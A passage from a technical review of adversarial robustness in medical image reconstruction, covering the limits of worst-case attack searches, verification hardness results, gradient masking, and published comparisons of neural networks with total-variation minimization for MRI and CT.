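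Random restarts don't help, because a random unit vector in 100 dimensions typically has a component of about 0.1 along any given direction, and the probability that its component along u exceeds 0.9 is below 10⁻³⁵. A million restarts would almost certainly all find an error of 1, which is one fifth of the true worst case. Random noise of the same size would miss the region just as reliably, so a noise test would not reveal the problem, and jittering around this signal would not correct it.

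Gradient ascent stops at stationary points, where the gradient is either zero or, at the edge of the budget, directed straight outwards, so that the projection undoes every step. Every maximum is stationary, but other points can be too. In the linear example, (0, 1) is a saddle. The error rises as e moves along the edge of the budget in either direction, so a slight random change to e is enough to escape. In the three-unit network, e₁ = ±1 is a local maximum. Every allowed perturbation nearby produces a smaller error, so running the search for longer makes no difference.

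Agreement between restarts does support a limited statistical conclusion. If a random start leads to a better maximum with probability p, all n restarts miss it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Agreement among 200 restarts therefore rules out, at 95% confidence, only values of p above about 1.5%. With ten restarts the figure is 26%, and Genzel and colleagues could run fewer than ten for their two-dimensional images. Even if p is tiny, the missed error may be large.

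The three-unit network is contrived, and it gives no reason to think that trained networks usually behave like this. A careful attacker could also find its worst case by searching with a larger budget first. With a budget of 10, nearly one random start in five activates the third unit, and the search then ends close to the direction of u. Shrinking that perturbation to length 1 gives the true maximum of 5.01. This precaution is useful, but it could also fail on a network whose sensitive region is limited in extent, because larger perturbations overshoot it.

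### The missing certificate

In the linear example, λ served as a certificate that anyone could use to check that nothing exceeds 13.5. In a network, each ReLU adds a quadratic constraint with its own multiplier, because z = max(0, a) holds exactly when z ≥ 0, z ≥ a and z(z − a) = 0. Suitable multipliers still give an upper bound, but strong duality need not hold, so even the lowest such bound may lie well above the true maximum. If it lies above the best attack found, nobody can tell from the two numbers whether the bound is too loose, the attack is too weak, or both.

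The gap sometimes closes. *Local Lipschitz Constant Computation of ReLU-FNNs* (Ebihara, Dai et al., 2023) uses a semidefinite program, a convex optimization problem over matrices, to bound how strongly a network can magnify changes near one input. It then uses the program's dual to test whether the bound is exact. These programs are intractable for practical networks with hundreds of ReLUs, so the paper also proposes replacing the network with a smaller one that behaves identically near that input. For comparison, a single 64-channel convolutional layer processing a 256 × 256 image has 4.2 million ReLUs.

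Genzel and colleagues acknowledge that their attack has no certificate of optimality and instead offer the consistency of their results as evidence.

### What the hardness theorems imply

Results from complexity theory make it unlikely that anyone will find a certificate that works for every network and is quick to compute.

The basic verification problem is to decide whether a network's output stays at or below a threshold t for every input in a given set. Computing the worst-case error exactly is at least as hard. If a network has one output and the true value is set below everything it can output within the budget, the error is the output minus that true value. The largest error therefore gives the largest output, which can be compared with t.

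*Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) proves that verification is coNP-hard even for networks with one hidden layer and one output. This makes it at least as hard as showing that a logical formula has no solution. The theorem holds for any threshold and any set of inputs that contains an open set, such as any ℓ2 ball. Earlier proofs needed either many outputs or many layers.

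*Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) shows that even approximating a ReLU network's maximum within any multiplicative factor is NP-hard. A ReLU network is linear on each of finitely many pieces of its input space, so the paper also considers an exact algorithm that goes through the pieces one by one. The three-unit network has only four pieces, but a network with 100 inputs and one hidden layer of 1,000 units can have about 10¹⁴⁰. Under the exponential time hypothesis, a standard conjecture, no algorithm does fundamentally better than this enumeration on all networks.

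The Lipschitz constant, the largest ratio of output change to input change, would give an upper bound on the worst-case error, but it is also hard to compute:

- *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks* (2018) proves that exact computation is NP-hard for two-layer ReLU networks. The proof starts from the hardness of quadratic optimization over a hypercube.
- *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks* (2020) rules out good approximations in the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ norms. Under the exponential time hypothesis, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an estimate within a factor that grows almost as fast as the size of the network's description.
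- Froese and colleagues found an easier case. If the network is built so that its output is a convex function of its input, the ℓ1 Lipschitz constant takes only polynomial time. But *Convex Networks Remain Hard to Certify* (2026) establishes hardness for such networks in the Euclidean norm, the one that most reconstruction studies use.

These theorems concern what an algorithm can guarantee for all networks. If a gradient search with a moderate number of steps always reached the maximum, it would solve NP-hard problems quickly. So, under standard assumptions, every fast attack misses the maximum on some networks. The theorems do not imply that a particular trained U-Net is one of these networks, or that a particular attack on it missed the maximum. They also do not establish whether the maximum is easier to find for trained networks than for the networks in the proofs, which researchers construct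 to encode logic puzzles.

*Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) shows that hard constructions like these do not always depend on precisely tuned weights, since some remain hard after slight random changes. The proof turns a logical formula with m clauses into a network with four ReLUs per clause. The network's maximum output is (m − k)/3, where k is the smallest number of clauses that an assignment of true and false values can leave unsatisfied. With 3,000 clauses, the maximum is 1,000 if some assignment satisfies them all, and at most 900 if every assignment fails at least a tenth of them. Telling these two cases apart is already NP-hard. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1/2048 on every weight and bias is very unlikely to close such a wide gap, because both the gap and the typical effect of the noise grow in proportion to m. Soltanalian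 states that the theorem does not show that typical trained networks are hard to verify.

Exact verifiers sometimes succeed on individual networks. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) describes an annual contest in which each task consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A tool can prove the property, find a counterexample or give no answer. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, calculates linear bounds on what the units can output and, where those bounds are too loose, splits the problem into cases. Ladner and colleagues still call neural network verification an open problem.

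Under the contest's rules, when two tools disagree, the one that reports a violation must supply the input that causes it, and the organizers run the network on that input. No equally simple check exists for the claim that there is no violation. For a reconstruction network, a verifier would have to bound the combined error of tens of thousands of pixels under changes to thousands of measurements. If it ran out of time, the worst-case error would remain unknown.

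### Masked gradients

The third unit in the example has a gradient of exactly zero over nearly all of the allowed perturbations. A whole reconstruction method can have the same problem for more ordinary reasons, such as rounding its output to whole grey levels. A small change in the measurements then usually leaves the output unchanged, so the computed gradient is zero and the attack never moves from its starting point. The worst-case error is almost the same as without rounding, since rounding changes each pixel by at most half a grey level. Researchers call this problem gradient masking.

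The best-known warning comes from research on classifiers. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences accepted that year at a major machine-learning conference. The defences had no proofs, but were claimed to be robust against attackers with full access to the network. Seven of them relied on making gradients useless to an attacker. New attacks completely defeated six of the seven, reducing the classifiers' accuracy to 9% or less, and partly defeated the other, which kept 55% accuracy.

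Athalye and colleagues distinguished three causes, and each has a counterpart in image reconstruction:

| Problem with the gradient | Remedy for classifiers | Where it can arise in reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| Missing or incorrect, because an operation is not differentiable or is numerically unstable | Run the operation normally, but use a smooth approximation when computing the gradient | Rounding; numerical errors in an unrolled classical solver |
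| Random, because the method draws random numbers | Average the gradient over many draws | Diffusion samplers |
| Vanishing or exploding, because the computation is very deep | Rewrite the problem in variables that avoid the long computation | Solvers and samplers with thousands of steps |

A search for the worst case can fail on these reconstruction methods even though their designers were not trying to obstruct an attacker.

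Athalye and colleagues also listed signs that an attack has failed, such as an iterative attack doing worse than a single-step one, or random sampling succeeding where a gradient search fails. Some of their checks apply directly to reconstruction. The largest error found should never fall when the budget grows, and a perturbation made for another method should not do more damage than one made for the method being tested.

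Another check is to run the attack with a very large budget. Let x′ be an image of a different patient. The perturbation e = A(x′ − x) replaces the measurements of x with those of x′, so an accurate network returns x′. An attack with a budget of at least ‖A(x′ − x)‖ should therefore produce an error of about ‖x′ − x‖ or more. If it produces a much smaller error, the search is failing.

Published results may already contain a violation of this kind. In *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Low dose CT Recovery*, Gandikota, Chandramouli and colleagues (2023) attacked six CT methods by searching for a separate perturbation for each of 100 scans, using 20 steps, and for a single perturbation shared by all the scans. Under the same cap, the worst perturbation for a scan harms it at least as much as any shared one. Yet the shared perturbation did more damage on average to all six methods, at all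 three noise levels.

At the highest level, filtered back-projection had an average peak signal-to-noise ratio (a logarithmic measure of image quality) of 13.0 decibels with separate perturbations and 9.9 with the shared one, so the shared perturbation caused an error more than 40% larger. The caps were percentages of each scan's intensity range, so the shared perturbation may have exceeded the cap for some scans. If it did not, the separate searches fell well short of the worst case even for a linear method.

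Passing such checks is weaker evidence than failing them. After 2018, researchers began to take the absence of Athalye and colleagues' five warning signs as sufficient evidence that a defence did not depend on masked gradients. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) argue that the five signs are not a conclusive test because they do not cover every case, particularly for defences that inject random noise. Athalye and colleagues had also warned that the list might be incomplete. The three-unit network would pass several of the checks at a budget of 1, because random sampling finds nothing worse than the gradient search does, and the error never falls as the budget grows.

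### Rankings of methods

Attacks that miss the worst case are especially misleading when a study compares two methods. Suppose that attacks produce an error of 2 on method P and 3 on method Q. Both numbers are only lower bounds on the worst-case error, so P's worst case could still be larger than Q's. Showing that P is more robust would require proving an upper bound below 3 on P's error.

In MRI experiments by Darestani and colleagues, the untrained ConvDecoder appeared slightly more robust than the U-Net and ℓ1-minimization, both of which appeared slightly more robust than VarNet. They did not rank the methods on this basis, because the search might have found the worst case for ℓ1-minimization but not for the U-Net. They used one search for the two trained networks and a different one for the two untrained methods, so the apparent ranking could be an artefact of one search being better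 than the other. They added that the same problem affects every current method of finding adversarial perturbations, including those of Antun and colleagues and of Genzel and colleagues.

Missing the worst case matters more when the measured difference between two methods is small. Gandikota and colleagues concluded that deep networks for CT are significantly more vulnerable than classical methods, whereas Genzel and colleagues had found networks at least as robust as TV minimization. At the lowest noise level, Gandikota and colleagues' attacks reduced TV minimization to 25.2 decibels, a learned gradient descent network to 21.1, and an unrolled network called Learned Primal-Dual to 9.5. The error of Learned Primal-Dual was therefore about six times that of TV minimization, so the search on TV minimization would have had to miss most of the possible damage to reverse their order. The error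 of the learned gradient descent network was only about 1.6 times as large. If the search on TV minimization fell short by as much as the shared perturbation suggests for filtered back-projection, correcting for that would remove most of this smaller difference.

Gandikota and colleagues also report the largest ratio of output change to perturbation size in 1,500 attacks on each method, which was 143 for Learned Primal-Dual and 16.5 for TV minimization. They note that these ratios are lower bounds on the Lipschitz constant. Learned Primal-Dual can therefore magnify a perturbation at least 143 times, but TV minimization might do so too, on a perturbation that the attacks did not find.

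The strength of the searches may not explain all of the disagreement with Genzel and colleagues, since the two studies also used different norms, images and networks. But the finding that networks are at least as robust as TV minimization depends on a thorough attack on the networks, while the finding that classical methods are more robust depends on a thorough attack on the classical methods.

Running the same search for the same number of steps on every method makes a comparison more even, but not necessarily fair, because the search can work well on one method and badly on another. It also helps to try every perturbation on every method and record the largest error for each method. Darestani and colleagues applied each perturbation to all four methods. Those found for the U-Net had a relatively mild effect on ℓ1-minimization, and those found for ℓ1-minimization had only a mild effect on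 the U-Net. Swapping perturbations between these two methods therefore revealed no larger errors than each method's own search had found, but both searches could still have missed worse perturbations.

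## Experiments that measure the total error under attack

Researchers have argued since 2018 about whether reconstruction networks are less stable than classical methods. Much of the evidence comes from experiments that attack a method and measure the error over the whole image. The earliest of these experiments attacked only networks.

In *Some Investigations on Robustness of Deep Learning in Limited Angle Tomography* (2018), Huang, Würfl and colleagues trained a U-Net on 221 slices from 17 patients to remove artefacts from simulated CT scans that covered only 120 degrees. They tested it on a slice from another patient, with a small artificial lesion added. On noiseless data, the network restored most of the anatomy and showed the lesion clearly. Poisson noise, the ordinary randomness of photon counts, made the lesion almost disappear and shifted the skin in the image by up to 1 cm, although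 the result looked free of artefacts.

Retraining on noisy data brought the lesion back under random noise, slightly blurred. But a 32-step gradient search found a perturbation that removed the lesion from the output of both the original and the retrained network.

This test used one slice and did not attack a classical method, so it could not show whether the network was unusually fragile. Genzel and colleagues also objected that limited-angle data provably lack the information any method would need to recover some parts of an image robustly. They added that Huang and colleagues had perturbed the crude image that enters the U-Net, and that such a perturbation does not correspond to noise in the measurements.

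### Six published networks

Antun and colleagues tested six networks from the literature for three kinds of instability, in a 2019 preprint that appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2020. They searched for tiny perturbations, and they also added small but clearly visible details, such as playing-card symbols and the words "CAN U SEE IT", to check whether these survived reconstruction. Finally, they varied the number of measurements, because a good method should improve with more data.

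| Network | Task and share of data sampled | Tiny perturbation | Small added detail | More measurements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep MRI | heart MRI, 33% | severe artefacts | preserved | better |
| AUTOMAP | brain MRI, 60% | severe artefacts | preserved | network cannot accept them |
| MRI-VN | 15-coil knee MRI, 15% | severe artefacts | somewhat degraded | no better |
| Med 50 | CT, 50 views, trained on medical images | severe artefacts, but less unstable than the three above | – | worse |
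| Ell 50 | CT, 50 views, trained on ellipses | – | lost | worse |
| DAGAN | brain MRI, 20% | – | blurred | worse |

(A dash marks a combination for which the main article describes no result.)

Networks that did well on one test tended to do badly on another. Deep MRI preserved every added symbol, although its training images contained none. But tiny perturbations could make its output almost unrecognisable. Med 50 was the least sensitive of the four networks with perturbation results. This is surprising because Med 50 inverts the Radon transform, a less stable problem than inverting the Fourier transform.

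The Deep MRI results also show a weakness of total error as a measure of harm. Antun and colleagues used three perturbations of increasing size. The largest produced an image that a doctor would reject as physically impossible. The smallest was invisible and caused less damage, but its artefacts were hard to tell from anatomy, so the image with the smaller error might mislead a doctor.

For comparison, Antun and colleagues gave the same perturbed data to a classical method that combines total variation with shearlets, a relative of wavelets. The perturbations hardly affected its images. This is good evidence that the perturbed data still contained enough information for a good image, so the networks' failures on those data were avoidable. The comparison could not establish that the instabilities were exclusive to networks, which Antun and colleagues also wanted to show, because they never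 searched for perturbations that would harm the classical method.

Their results are mainly pictures of individual reconstructions. These show that damaging perturbations exist for these networks, but they do not measure how the networks compare with one another or with the classical method.

### Attacks on total-variation minimization

Genzel and colleagues attacked TV minimization directly. They trained more than 25 networks, and the study took over two years of GPU time. For each method, they plotted two noise-to-error curves, one for attacks and one for random noise. The curves show the relative error, ‖f(Ax + e) − x‖/‖x‖, against the relative size of the perturbation, ‖e‖/‖Ax‖.

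The first two problems were small, and every measurement in them was a random weighted sum of the signal's values. One had piecewise constant signals with 256 values and 100 measurements, and the other had handwritten digits with 784 pixels and 300 measurements. Next came the MRI and CT simulations described in the first section, which used pictures of overlapping ellipses. The last problem used real knee images from fastMRI, a public dataset, with 17,178 simulated measurements for each image of 320 × 320 (102,400) pixels.

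In every scenario, Genzel and colleagues found networks at least as robust to attack as TV minimization. The piecewise constant signals are especially informative because TV minimization recovers them exactly when there is no noise, while a network still makes small errors. The networks were nevertheless more robust overall, and better accuracy on clean data cannot explain that result.

The networks' advantage on the knee images may come partly from their smaller error without noise. Suppose a network has a relative error of 2% on clean data and gains three percentage points for every 1% of perturbation, while TV minimization starts at 6% and gains two. The network has the smaller total error for all perturbations below 4%, even though it is more sensitive. A doctor who needs an accurate image should care about the total error, but someone studying stability should also look at how fast the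 error grows with the perturbation.

The ellipse images gave the most concrete limits. The networks' reconstructions were sharp, with almost imperceptible errors, at up to 3% adversarial noise for Fourier measurements and up to 1% for Radon measurements. At the highest noise levels, false ellipses appeared in the networks' reconstructions. TV minimization failed differently, breaking smooth areas into flat steps, losing fine detail and adding small dots, but its total error under attack was similar to the networks'.

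On the knee images, TV minimization blurred fine details until they resembled an oil painting, and the blurring increased with the perturbation. The networks kept the images sharp, but large perturbations produced tiny vessel-like structures in the fat surrounding the central region, which stayed mostly intact. Random noise of the same size did not produce these structures. Attacks also damaged the TV minimization reconstructions much more than random noise did, and the gap was comparable to that for the networks.

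Several details of the set-up favoured TV minimization. Genzel and colleagues tuned it to the size of the perturbation, which nobody would know in advance for a real scan. They also set the highest noise level in each scenario at the point where TV minimization no longer gave an acceptable image. The networks' advantage therefore did not come from poor tuning of TV minimization.

There is less evidence for CT than for MRI. Differentiating the Radon transform took so much computation that Genzel and colleagues showed individual CT reconstructions from TV minimization and one U-Net, but no averaged curves. The knee experiment used real anatomy, but its single-coil measurements were simulated from finished images, so they left out the coil sensitivities and scanner faults that affect raw data.

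The conclusions of the two studies could both be right if robust networks are easy to train but many published ones are fragile. Antun and colleagues generalized from networks that others had designed, while Genzel and colleagues trained their own and said they were not claiming that every network is stable.

### Perturbations tailored to each method

Antun and colleagues also concluded that classical methods resist these perturbations. Darestani and colleagues tested this conclusion on raw multi-coil data from ten randomly chosen fastMRI knee scans, keeping a quarter of the k-space lines.

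All four of their methods (the U-Net, VarNet, ℓ1-minimization and the ConvDecoder) were vulnerable to the perturbations made for them. Together with the mild effects of swapped perturbations, this gives a simple pattern for the U-Net and ℓ1-minimization:

| Perturbation made for | Damage to the U-Net | Damage to ℓ1-minimization |
|---|---|---|
| the U-Net | large | mild |
| ℓ1-minimization | mild | large |

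Antun and colleagues tested only the kind of perturbation in the first row, and correctly observed that perturbations made for networks did little harm to a classical method. Darestani and colleagues added the second row, which shows that the classical method has weaknesses of its own. Their results are compatible with the earlier ones, but remove the support for the conclusion that only networks are unstable.

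A simple calculation shows why such a pattern is unsurprising. Suppose that a linear method acts on a space of 10,000 measurements, magnifying the component of a perturbation along one direction by 100 and leaving the size of the rest unchanged. A perturbation of length 1 along that direction causes an error of 100. A perturbation of the same length made for an unrelated method typically has a component of only about 0.01 along it. Magnification increases that component to 1, so the total error is about 1.4, which is little worse than random noise would cause.

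Darestani and colleagues did not find that the trained networks were more sensitive than the classical method, but they warned that an imperfect search for perturbations cannot support an exact ranking. Their curves also average only ten images of one body part at one acceleration. Their study is still closer to clinical MRI than the simulations by Genzel and colleagues, because they used measurements from 15 coils and included VarNet, which was then the best network on fastMRI.

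### Contrary evidence from low-dose CT

Gandikota and colleagues also attacked classical methods, but reached the opposite conclusion from Genzel and colleagues. Using simulated low-dose human chest scans, they compared filtered back-projection and TV minimization with four networks: FBP-Unet, which cleans up a filtered back-projection; iRadonMap, which also learns the back-projection step; and two unrolled networks, learned gradient descent and Learned Primal-Dual. They limited the change in any single measurement (an ℓ∞ bound) to 1%, 2.5% or 5% of the scan's intensity range.

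The table gives their average peak signal-to-noise ratios in decibels, where a higher number means a better image. The last column converts the difference between the clean result and the result under the 1% attack into a ratio of root-mean-square errors.

| Method | Clean | 1% cap | 5% cap | Growth of the error at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered back-projection | 30.4 | 25.2 | 13.0 | 1.8 times |
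| TV minimization | 31.6 | 25.2 | 13.0 | 2.1 times |
| Learned gradient descent | 34.6 | 21.1 | 8.6 | 4.7 times |
| iRadonMap | 33.9 | 18.0 | 6.2 | 6.3 times |
| FBP-Unet | 35.5 | 18.4 | 7.4 | 7.1 times |
| Learned Primal-Dual | 35.7 | 9.5 | 0.4 | 21 times |

Every network beat both classical methods on clean data but did worse than both at the smallest perturbation size. Learned Primal-Dual, which produced the best images on clean data, produced the worst under attack. At the 5% cap, its typical error was about 96% of the peak intensity, which made its output useless.

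Here the networks were more sensitive and also had larger total errors under attack, even though their errors were smaller without it. Weak searches may account for some of the smaller gaps in total error.

The same perturbation can degrade reconstructions for many patients. Gandikota and colleagues computed one shared perturbation from 100 scans, and it also degraded the reconstructions of 100 others. At the 1% cap, it reduced reconstruction quality on the new scans from 35.9 to 7.9 decibels for Learned Primal-Dual and from 31.9 to 23.3 for TV minimization. The experiment does not show that any real scanner fault resembles this perturbation.

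Gandikota and colleagues also applied the forward operator to each damaged image and compared the result with the unperturbed data. At the 5% cap, the image error of Learned Primal-Dual grew almost 60-fold, but its disagreement with the data grew only about 2.6-fold. Most of the damage to the network's output must therefore have been in directions that the forward operator maps to zero or strongly shrinks. For TV minimization, the disagreement grew by nearly the same factor, 2.5, although its images were far better, so a routine check against the measurements would hardly have distinguished the two methods.

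### Possible reasons for the disagreement

Some networks may lack robustness because they were trained without noise. Genzel and colleagues noted that the training of Antun and colleagues' networks did not seem to account for noise, and found that jittering made some of their own networks more robust. But AUTOMAP failed even though its training data included white noise. Gandikota and colleagues' networks and Huang and colleagues' second U-Net were not robust either, although they were trained on data with Poisson noise. Noise in training may be necessary for robustness in some cases, but it was not sufficient in these.

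The type and amount of training noise may matter more than its presence. Genzel and colleagues varied the strength of their Gaussian noise at random, from zero to a chosen maximum, so their networks trained on a wide range of noise levels. Training with Poisson noise at a fixed X-ray dose is less likely to prepare a network for stronger disturbances.

The two studies' perturbation budgets also differ. Gandikota and colleagues' attacks changed almost every measurement by nearly the full amount allowed, so a 1% cap would give a relative ℓ2 perturbation of about 2% if the root-mean-square measurement in a scan is half of its intensity range. Genzel and colleagues saw false ellipses in their own CT simulation at 2%, the largest CT attack they tested. Gandikota and colleagues' smallest attack may therefore have been about as strong, and a 5% cap would allow a much larger perturbation.

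This explains why the damage was greater, but not why TV minimization degraded so much less than the networks. The images may be part of the reason, because ellipses with gentle brightness gradients are easy to learn from 25,000 examples, while chests contain many kinds of fine structure. The two studies also used different network designs, sampling patterns and ways of tuning TV minimization, so their results cannot show which difference mattered most.

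### Where the question stands now

The tests of 2020 and 2021 showed that classical methods, like networks, have damaging perturbations. It is still unknown whether networks are more vulnerable, and the answer may depend on the network, the scanner and the perturbation budget. The newest studies of attacks on MRI networks confirm that current designs can fail badly, but they do not compare those networks with a classical method attacked by perturbations designed for it.

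Saberi, Zhang and Akçakaya (2025), in *Training-Free Adversarial Robustness in Computational MRI*, attacked MoDL-type unrolled networks on knee and brain scans with fourfold undersampling. Small perturbations severely distorted the images. Adversarial training, which adds attacks to the training data, reduced the artefacts but blurred the images. A second defence, SMUG, which averages the learned correction over random noise, failed to remove the artefacts.

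Their main attacks put an ℓ∞ cap on changes to the crude zero-filled image. In multi-coil MRI there are usually more measurements than pixels, so Saberi and colleagues could convert every image perturbation r into a measurement perturbation

w = A(AᵀA)⁻¹r,

with the conjugate transpose in place of Aᵀ for complex data. Applying Aᵀ to w gives back r, so a change in the recorded k-space values could in principle have caused each attack. However, w can be much larger than r. If A shrinks some image patterns to a tenth of their size, a perturbation r of norm 1 may require a w of norm 10. A change that is invisible in the image may therefore correspond to a substantial error in the scanner's data.

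Saberi and colleagues found that the damage appears mainly at the frequencies that the scanner skipped. The data-agreement steps of an unrolled network keep the recorded frequencies nearly correct. This is consistent with the small data mismatch that Gandikota and colleagues measured in CT. Saberi and colleagues also proved that the error at the recorded frequencies is at most a constant C times the norm of the measurement perturbation. C depends on the Lipschitz constant of the learned part and could be large, so the theorem alone does not guarantee that the recorded frequencies stay accurate.

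It also led to a defence that needs no retraining. The method simulates a new scan of the reconstructed image with a different mask, reconstructs again, and compares the result with the original data. Damage at the skipped frequencies enters the simulated scan and causes a mismatch. An optimizer then searches for a small correction to the input that restores agreement. In tests by Saberi and colleagues, the correction reduced the artefacts and kept the images sharp, even when the attacker knew about the defence.

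Saberi and colleagues also searched for more realistic perturbations. Electrical spikes in a scanner can corrupt a few isolated points of k-space and cause a striped pattern called a herringbone artefact. Strong spikes are visible even in a complete scan. The researchers limited the number and size of the spikes and found that weaker ones could still harm a network's reconstruction. They searched for the most damaging spikes, so the result does not show how often real spikes would cause such harm.

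Buğday and colleagues attacked pretrained U-Nets and VarNets on fastMRI data in 2026. Their perturbations changed the zero-filled images by only 1–2%, measured as normalized root-mean-square error, which divides the typical pixel error by the typical size of the image. The average change in the networks' output was far larger:

| Scans | U-Net | VarNet |
|---|---|---|
| Single-coil knee | 17% | not tested |
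| Multi-coil knee | 23% | 42% |
| Multi-coil brain | 76% | 10% |

Attacks changed the U-Net's reconstructions much more than VarNet's on brain scans, but changed VarNet's more on multi-coil knee scans. By peak signal-to-noise ratio, however, VarNet did better on the knee scans too, with 31.7 decibels against the U-Net's 28.5, so the choice between two common measures of total error can reverse a ranking. The U-Net's reconstructions of brain scans changed by 76% on average, with a standard deviation of 107 percentage points, so some must have changed far more than the average.

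These numbers probably understate the largest possible total error. The search optimized for inserting a small false detail and penalized changes elsewhere in the image, so any damage there was a side effect.

Evidence about attacks on diffusion methods is more limited. Han and colleagues trained on 13,651 brain scans and used 108 others for their transfer test. Image quality fell for the diffusion model and both conventional networks as the perturbations grew. Larger perturbations gave the diffusion images a grainy pattern resembling ordinary noise, which Han and colleagues thought doctors might find harder to recognise as an error. They suggested that total variation might offer better protection but did not test this.

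### A stability benchmark without attacks

Denker and colleagues published a stability benchmark for diffusion priors and related generative methods in 2026. It tests what happens when the images, the forward operator or the noise differ from those a method was built for. Unlike the attacks above, the benchmark does not search for a worst-case perturbation, so its results do not measure error under attack.

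The main experiments use simulated CT scans of walnuts, with 16 to 128 viewing angles and random Gaussian noise. Denker and colleagues compared the generative methods with TV minimization and with learned regularizers, which replace total variation with a penalty learned from images. With 16 angles, the best learned regularizer reached 29.6 decibels, the diffusion method DiffPIR 27.7, TV minimization 23.2 and diffusion posterior sampling 22.8.

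One test gradually reduced the noise in 128-angle scans to zero. As the noise falls, a sound method should approach the true image. TV minimization, the learned regularizers and PnP-Flow (a generative method related to diffusion) did. Diffusion posterior sampling did not become more accurate, and the mismatch between its images and the data was far larger than the noise could cause. This is a serious fault, but the test measures accuracy on nearly perfect data, not how much a method magnifies a small perturbation.

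The methods differed most when the training images were unlike the test images. Denker and colleagues retrained the methods on CT scans of human organs, artificial ellipses or photographs of celebrities, then tested them on CT scans of walnuts. Two diffusion methods, diffusion posterior sampling and RED-diff, always did worse than TV minimization, which needs no training images. So did PnP-Flow. DiffPIR beat TV minimization only after training on the photographs. A small learned regularizer with about 10,000 parameters was the only method that always had a better signal-to-noise ratio than TV minimization. The diffusion models had about 80 million parameters, and Denker and colleagues suspect that this capacity makes them depend too much on their training images.

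When the data left parts of the image uncertain, the learned regularizers tended to blur them, while the generative methods filled them with realistic but false structures that could agree with the measurements as well as a correct image would. Denker and colleagues therefore recommend learned regularizers over generative priors for scientific and medical imaging when the test images may differ from the training images. The recommendation does not cover post-processing or unrolled networks, which they left out because such networks are trained for one measurement task.

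## Experiments that aim at one region or a false detail

A false lesion a few pixels wide barely changes the total error of a reconstruction, but it may change a diagnosis. In a 256 × 256 image with brightness values between 0 and 1, an error of 0.02 at every pixel gives a total squared error of 65,536 × 0.0004 ≈ 26, and a doctor would hardly notice it. The total is the same if 26 pixels, a patch of about 5 × 5, are wrong by 1 and the rest are correct, but this error puts a white spot in a black region. Both images have a peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) of 34 decibels.

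Alaifari, Alberti and Gauksson (2022), in *Localized adversarial artifacts for compressed sensing MRI*, argue that the ℓ2 error misses the most harmful artefacts. An attack that maximises this total error puts the damage wherever it increases the error fastest, which may not be where it would mislead anyone. To find local damage, the attacker has to use a different objective.

### Local attacks on total-variation minimization

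Alaifari and colleagues adapted the code of Genzel and colleagues and used the same kind of simulated MRI scans of ellipses. Their attack maximizes

‖φ ⊙ (f(y + e) − f(y))‖₂ over all e with ‖e‖₂ ≤ η,

where ⊙ multiplies two images pixel by pixel, and φ is 1 inside a disk with a radius of 5 pixels and 0 elsewhere. The disk covers 81 of the 65,536 pixels, and damage outside it counts for nothing. The weakest spot in an image is not obvious in advance, so the attack runs once for each position on an 8 × 8 grid and keeps the perturbation that changes any single pixel the most. For 50 images, that makes 3,200 searches per method and noise level.

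The perturbed data may already contain the artefact. To check this, Alaifari and colleagues converted each perturbation e into a zero-filled image r, then divided the largest pixel change in the reconstruction by the largest pixel value in r. The table gives this amplification factor, averaged over the 50 images. Tira is a post-processing network and TiraFL is a fully learned one, both from the study by Genzel and colleagues.

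| Relative size of e | TV, 25 lines | TV, 40 lines | TV, 80 lines | Tira, 40 lines | TiraFL, 40 lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 8.1 | 6.2 | 3.2 | 7.3 | 7.4 |
| 1% | 9.1 | 5.6 | 3.6 | 5.9 | 5.7 |
| 2% | 9.1 | 5.9 | 3.2 | 3.2 | 3.6 |
| 4% | 9.1 | 6.9 | 3.2 | 2.4 | 2.3 |
| 8% | 9.8 | 5.9 | 3.1 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| 10% | 8.8 | 5.7 | 3.0 | 1.8 | 1.8 |

TV minimization turned a small bump in r into an isolated spike, often far brighter than anything in the true image. Its amplification factor stayed close to the number of pixels per measurement (9.4, 6.0 and 3.1 for the three masks).

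The networks amplified the bump less than TV minimization did only when the perturbation was about 2% or larger. At 0.5% and 1%, their averages were as high or slightly higher, but the results varied so much between images that the difference means little. The perturbation is also hardest to see at these two levels. At higher levels, r already contains a visible spike.

The networks were trained with jittering, which may explain part of their advantage. Alaifari and colleagues say jittering affects how well a network recovers detail, so they would expect different factors from networks trained with less noise.

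In transfer tests, a 4% perturbation made for Tira caused similar artefacts in all three methods, with the worst in TV minimization. A perturbation made for TV minimization left no visible artefact in the networks' images, and the networks even flattened the bump in r. Genzel and colleagues had noticed the same asymmetry with the false ellipses that their attacks produced. When they applied TV minimization to MRI data perturbed to attack an unrolled network, the same ellipses appeared. In CT, the ellipses were already present in the filtered back-projection. They concluded that the ellipses came from the perturbed measurements, not from the networks.

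### Why exact recovery leads to spikes

The spikes follow from the guarantees that make TV minimization attractive. Suppose a scanner records m of the n frequencies of a one-dimensional signal x with n values. Let δ be a spike, with the value 1 at one position and 0 everywhere else. Its Fourier transform has magnitude 1/√n at every frequency, so the perturbation e = Aδ, which is the recorded part of the spike, has norm √(m/n). Zero-filling smears the spike out and leaves a peak of only m/n, the largest value in r.

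Suppose a method recovers both x and x + δ exactly from their ideal measurements. Since Ax + e = A(x + δ), it returns x + δ when given the perturbed measurements of x. A bump of height m/n becomes a spike of height 1 in the reconstruction, so the amplification factor is n/m, which is 65,536/10,941 ≈ 6.0 for the 40-line mask.

Compressed sensing, the theory of recovering sparse signals from few measurements, guarantees both recoveries at once. With high probability, TV minimization recovers a signal with s jumps from a number of randomly chosen frequencies proportional to s·log n. Adding a spike creates at most two more jumps, so x + δ needs only slightly more measurements than x. With the fewest measurements this guarantee allows, the amplification factor grows at least in proportion to n/log n, which increases without limit as the resolution increases. A method that needs fewer measurements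 for exact recovery can amplify a spike more strongly.

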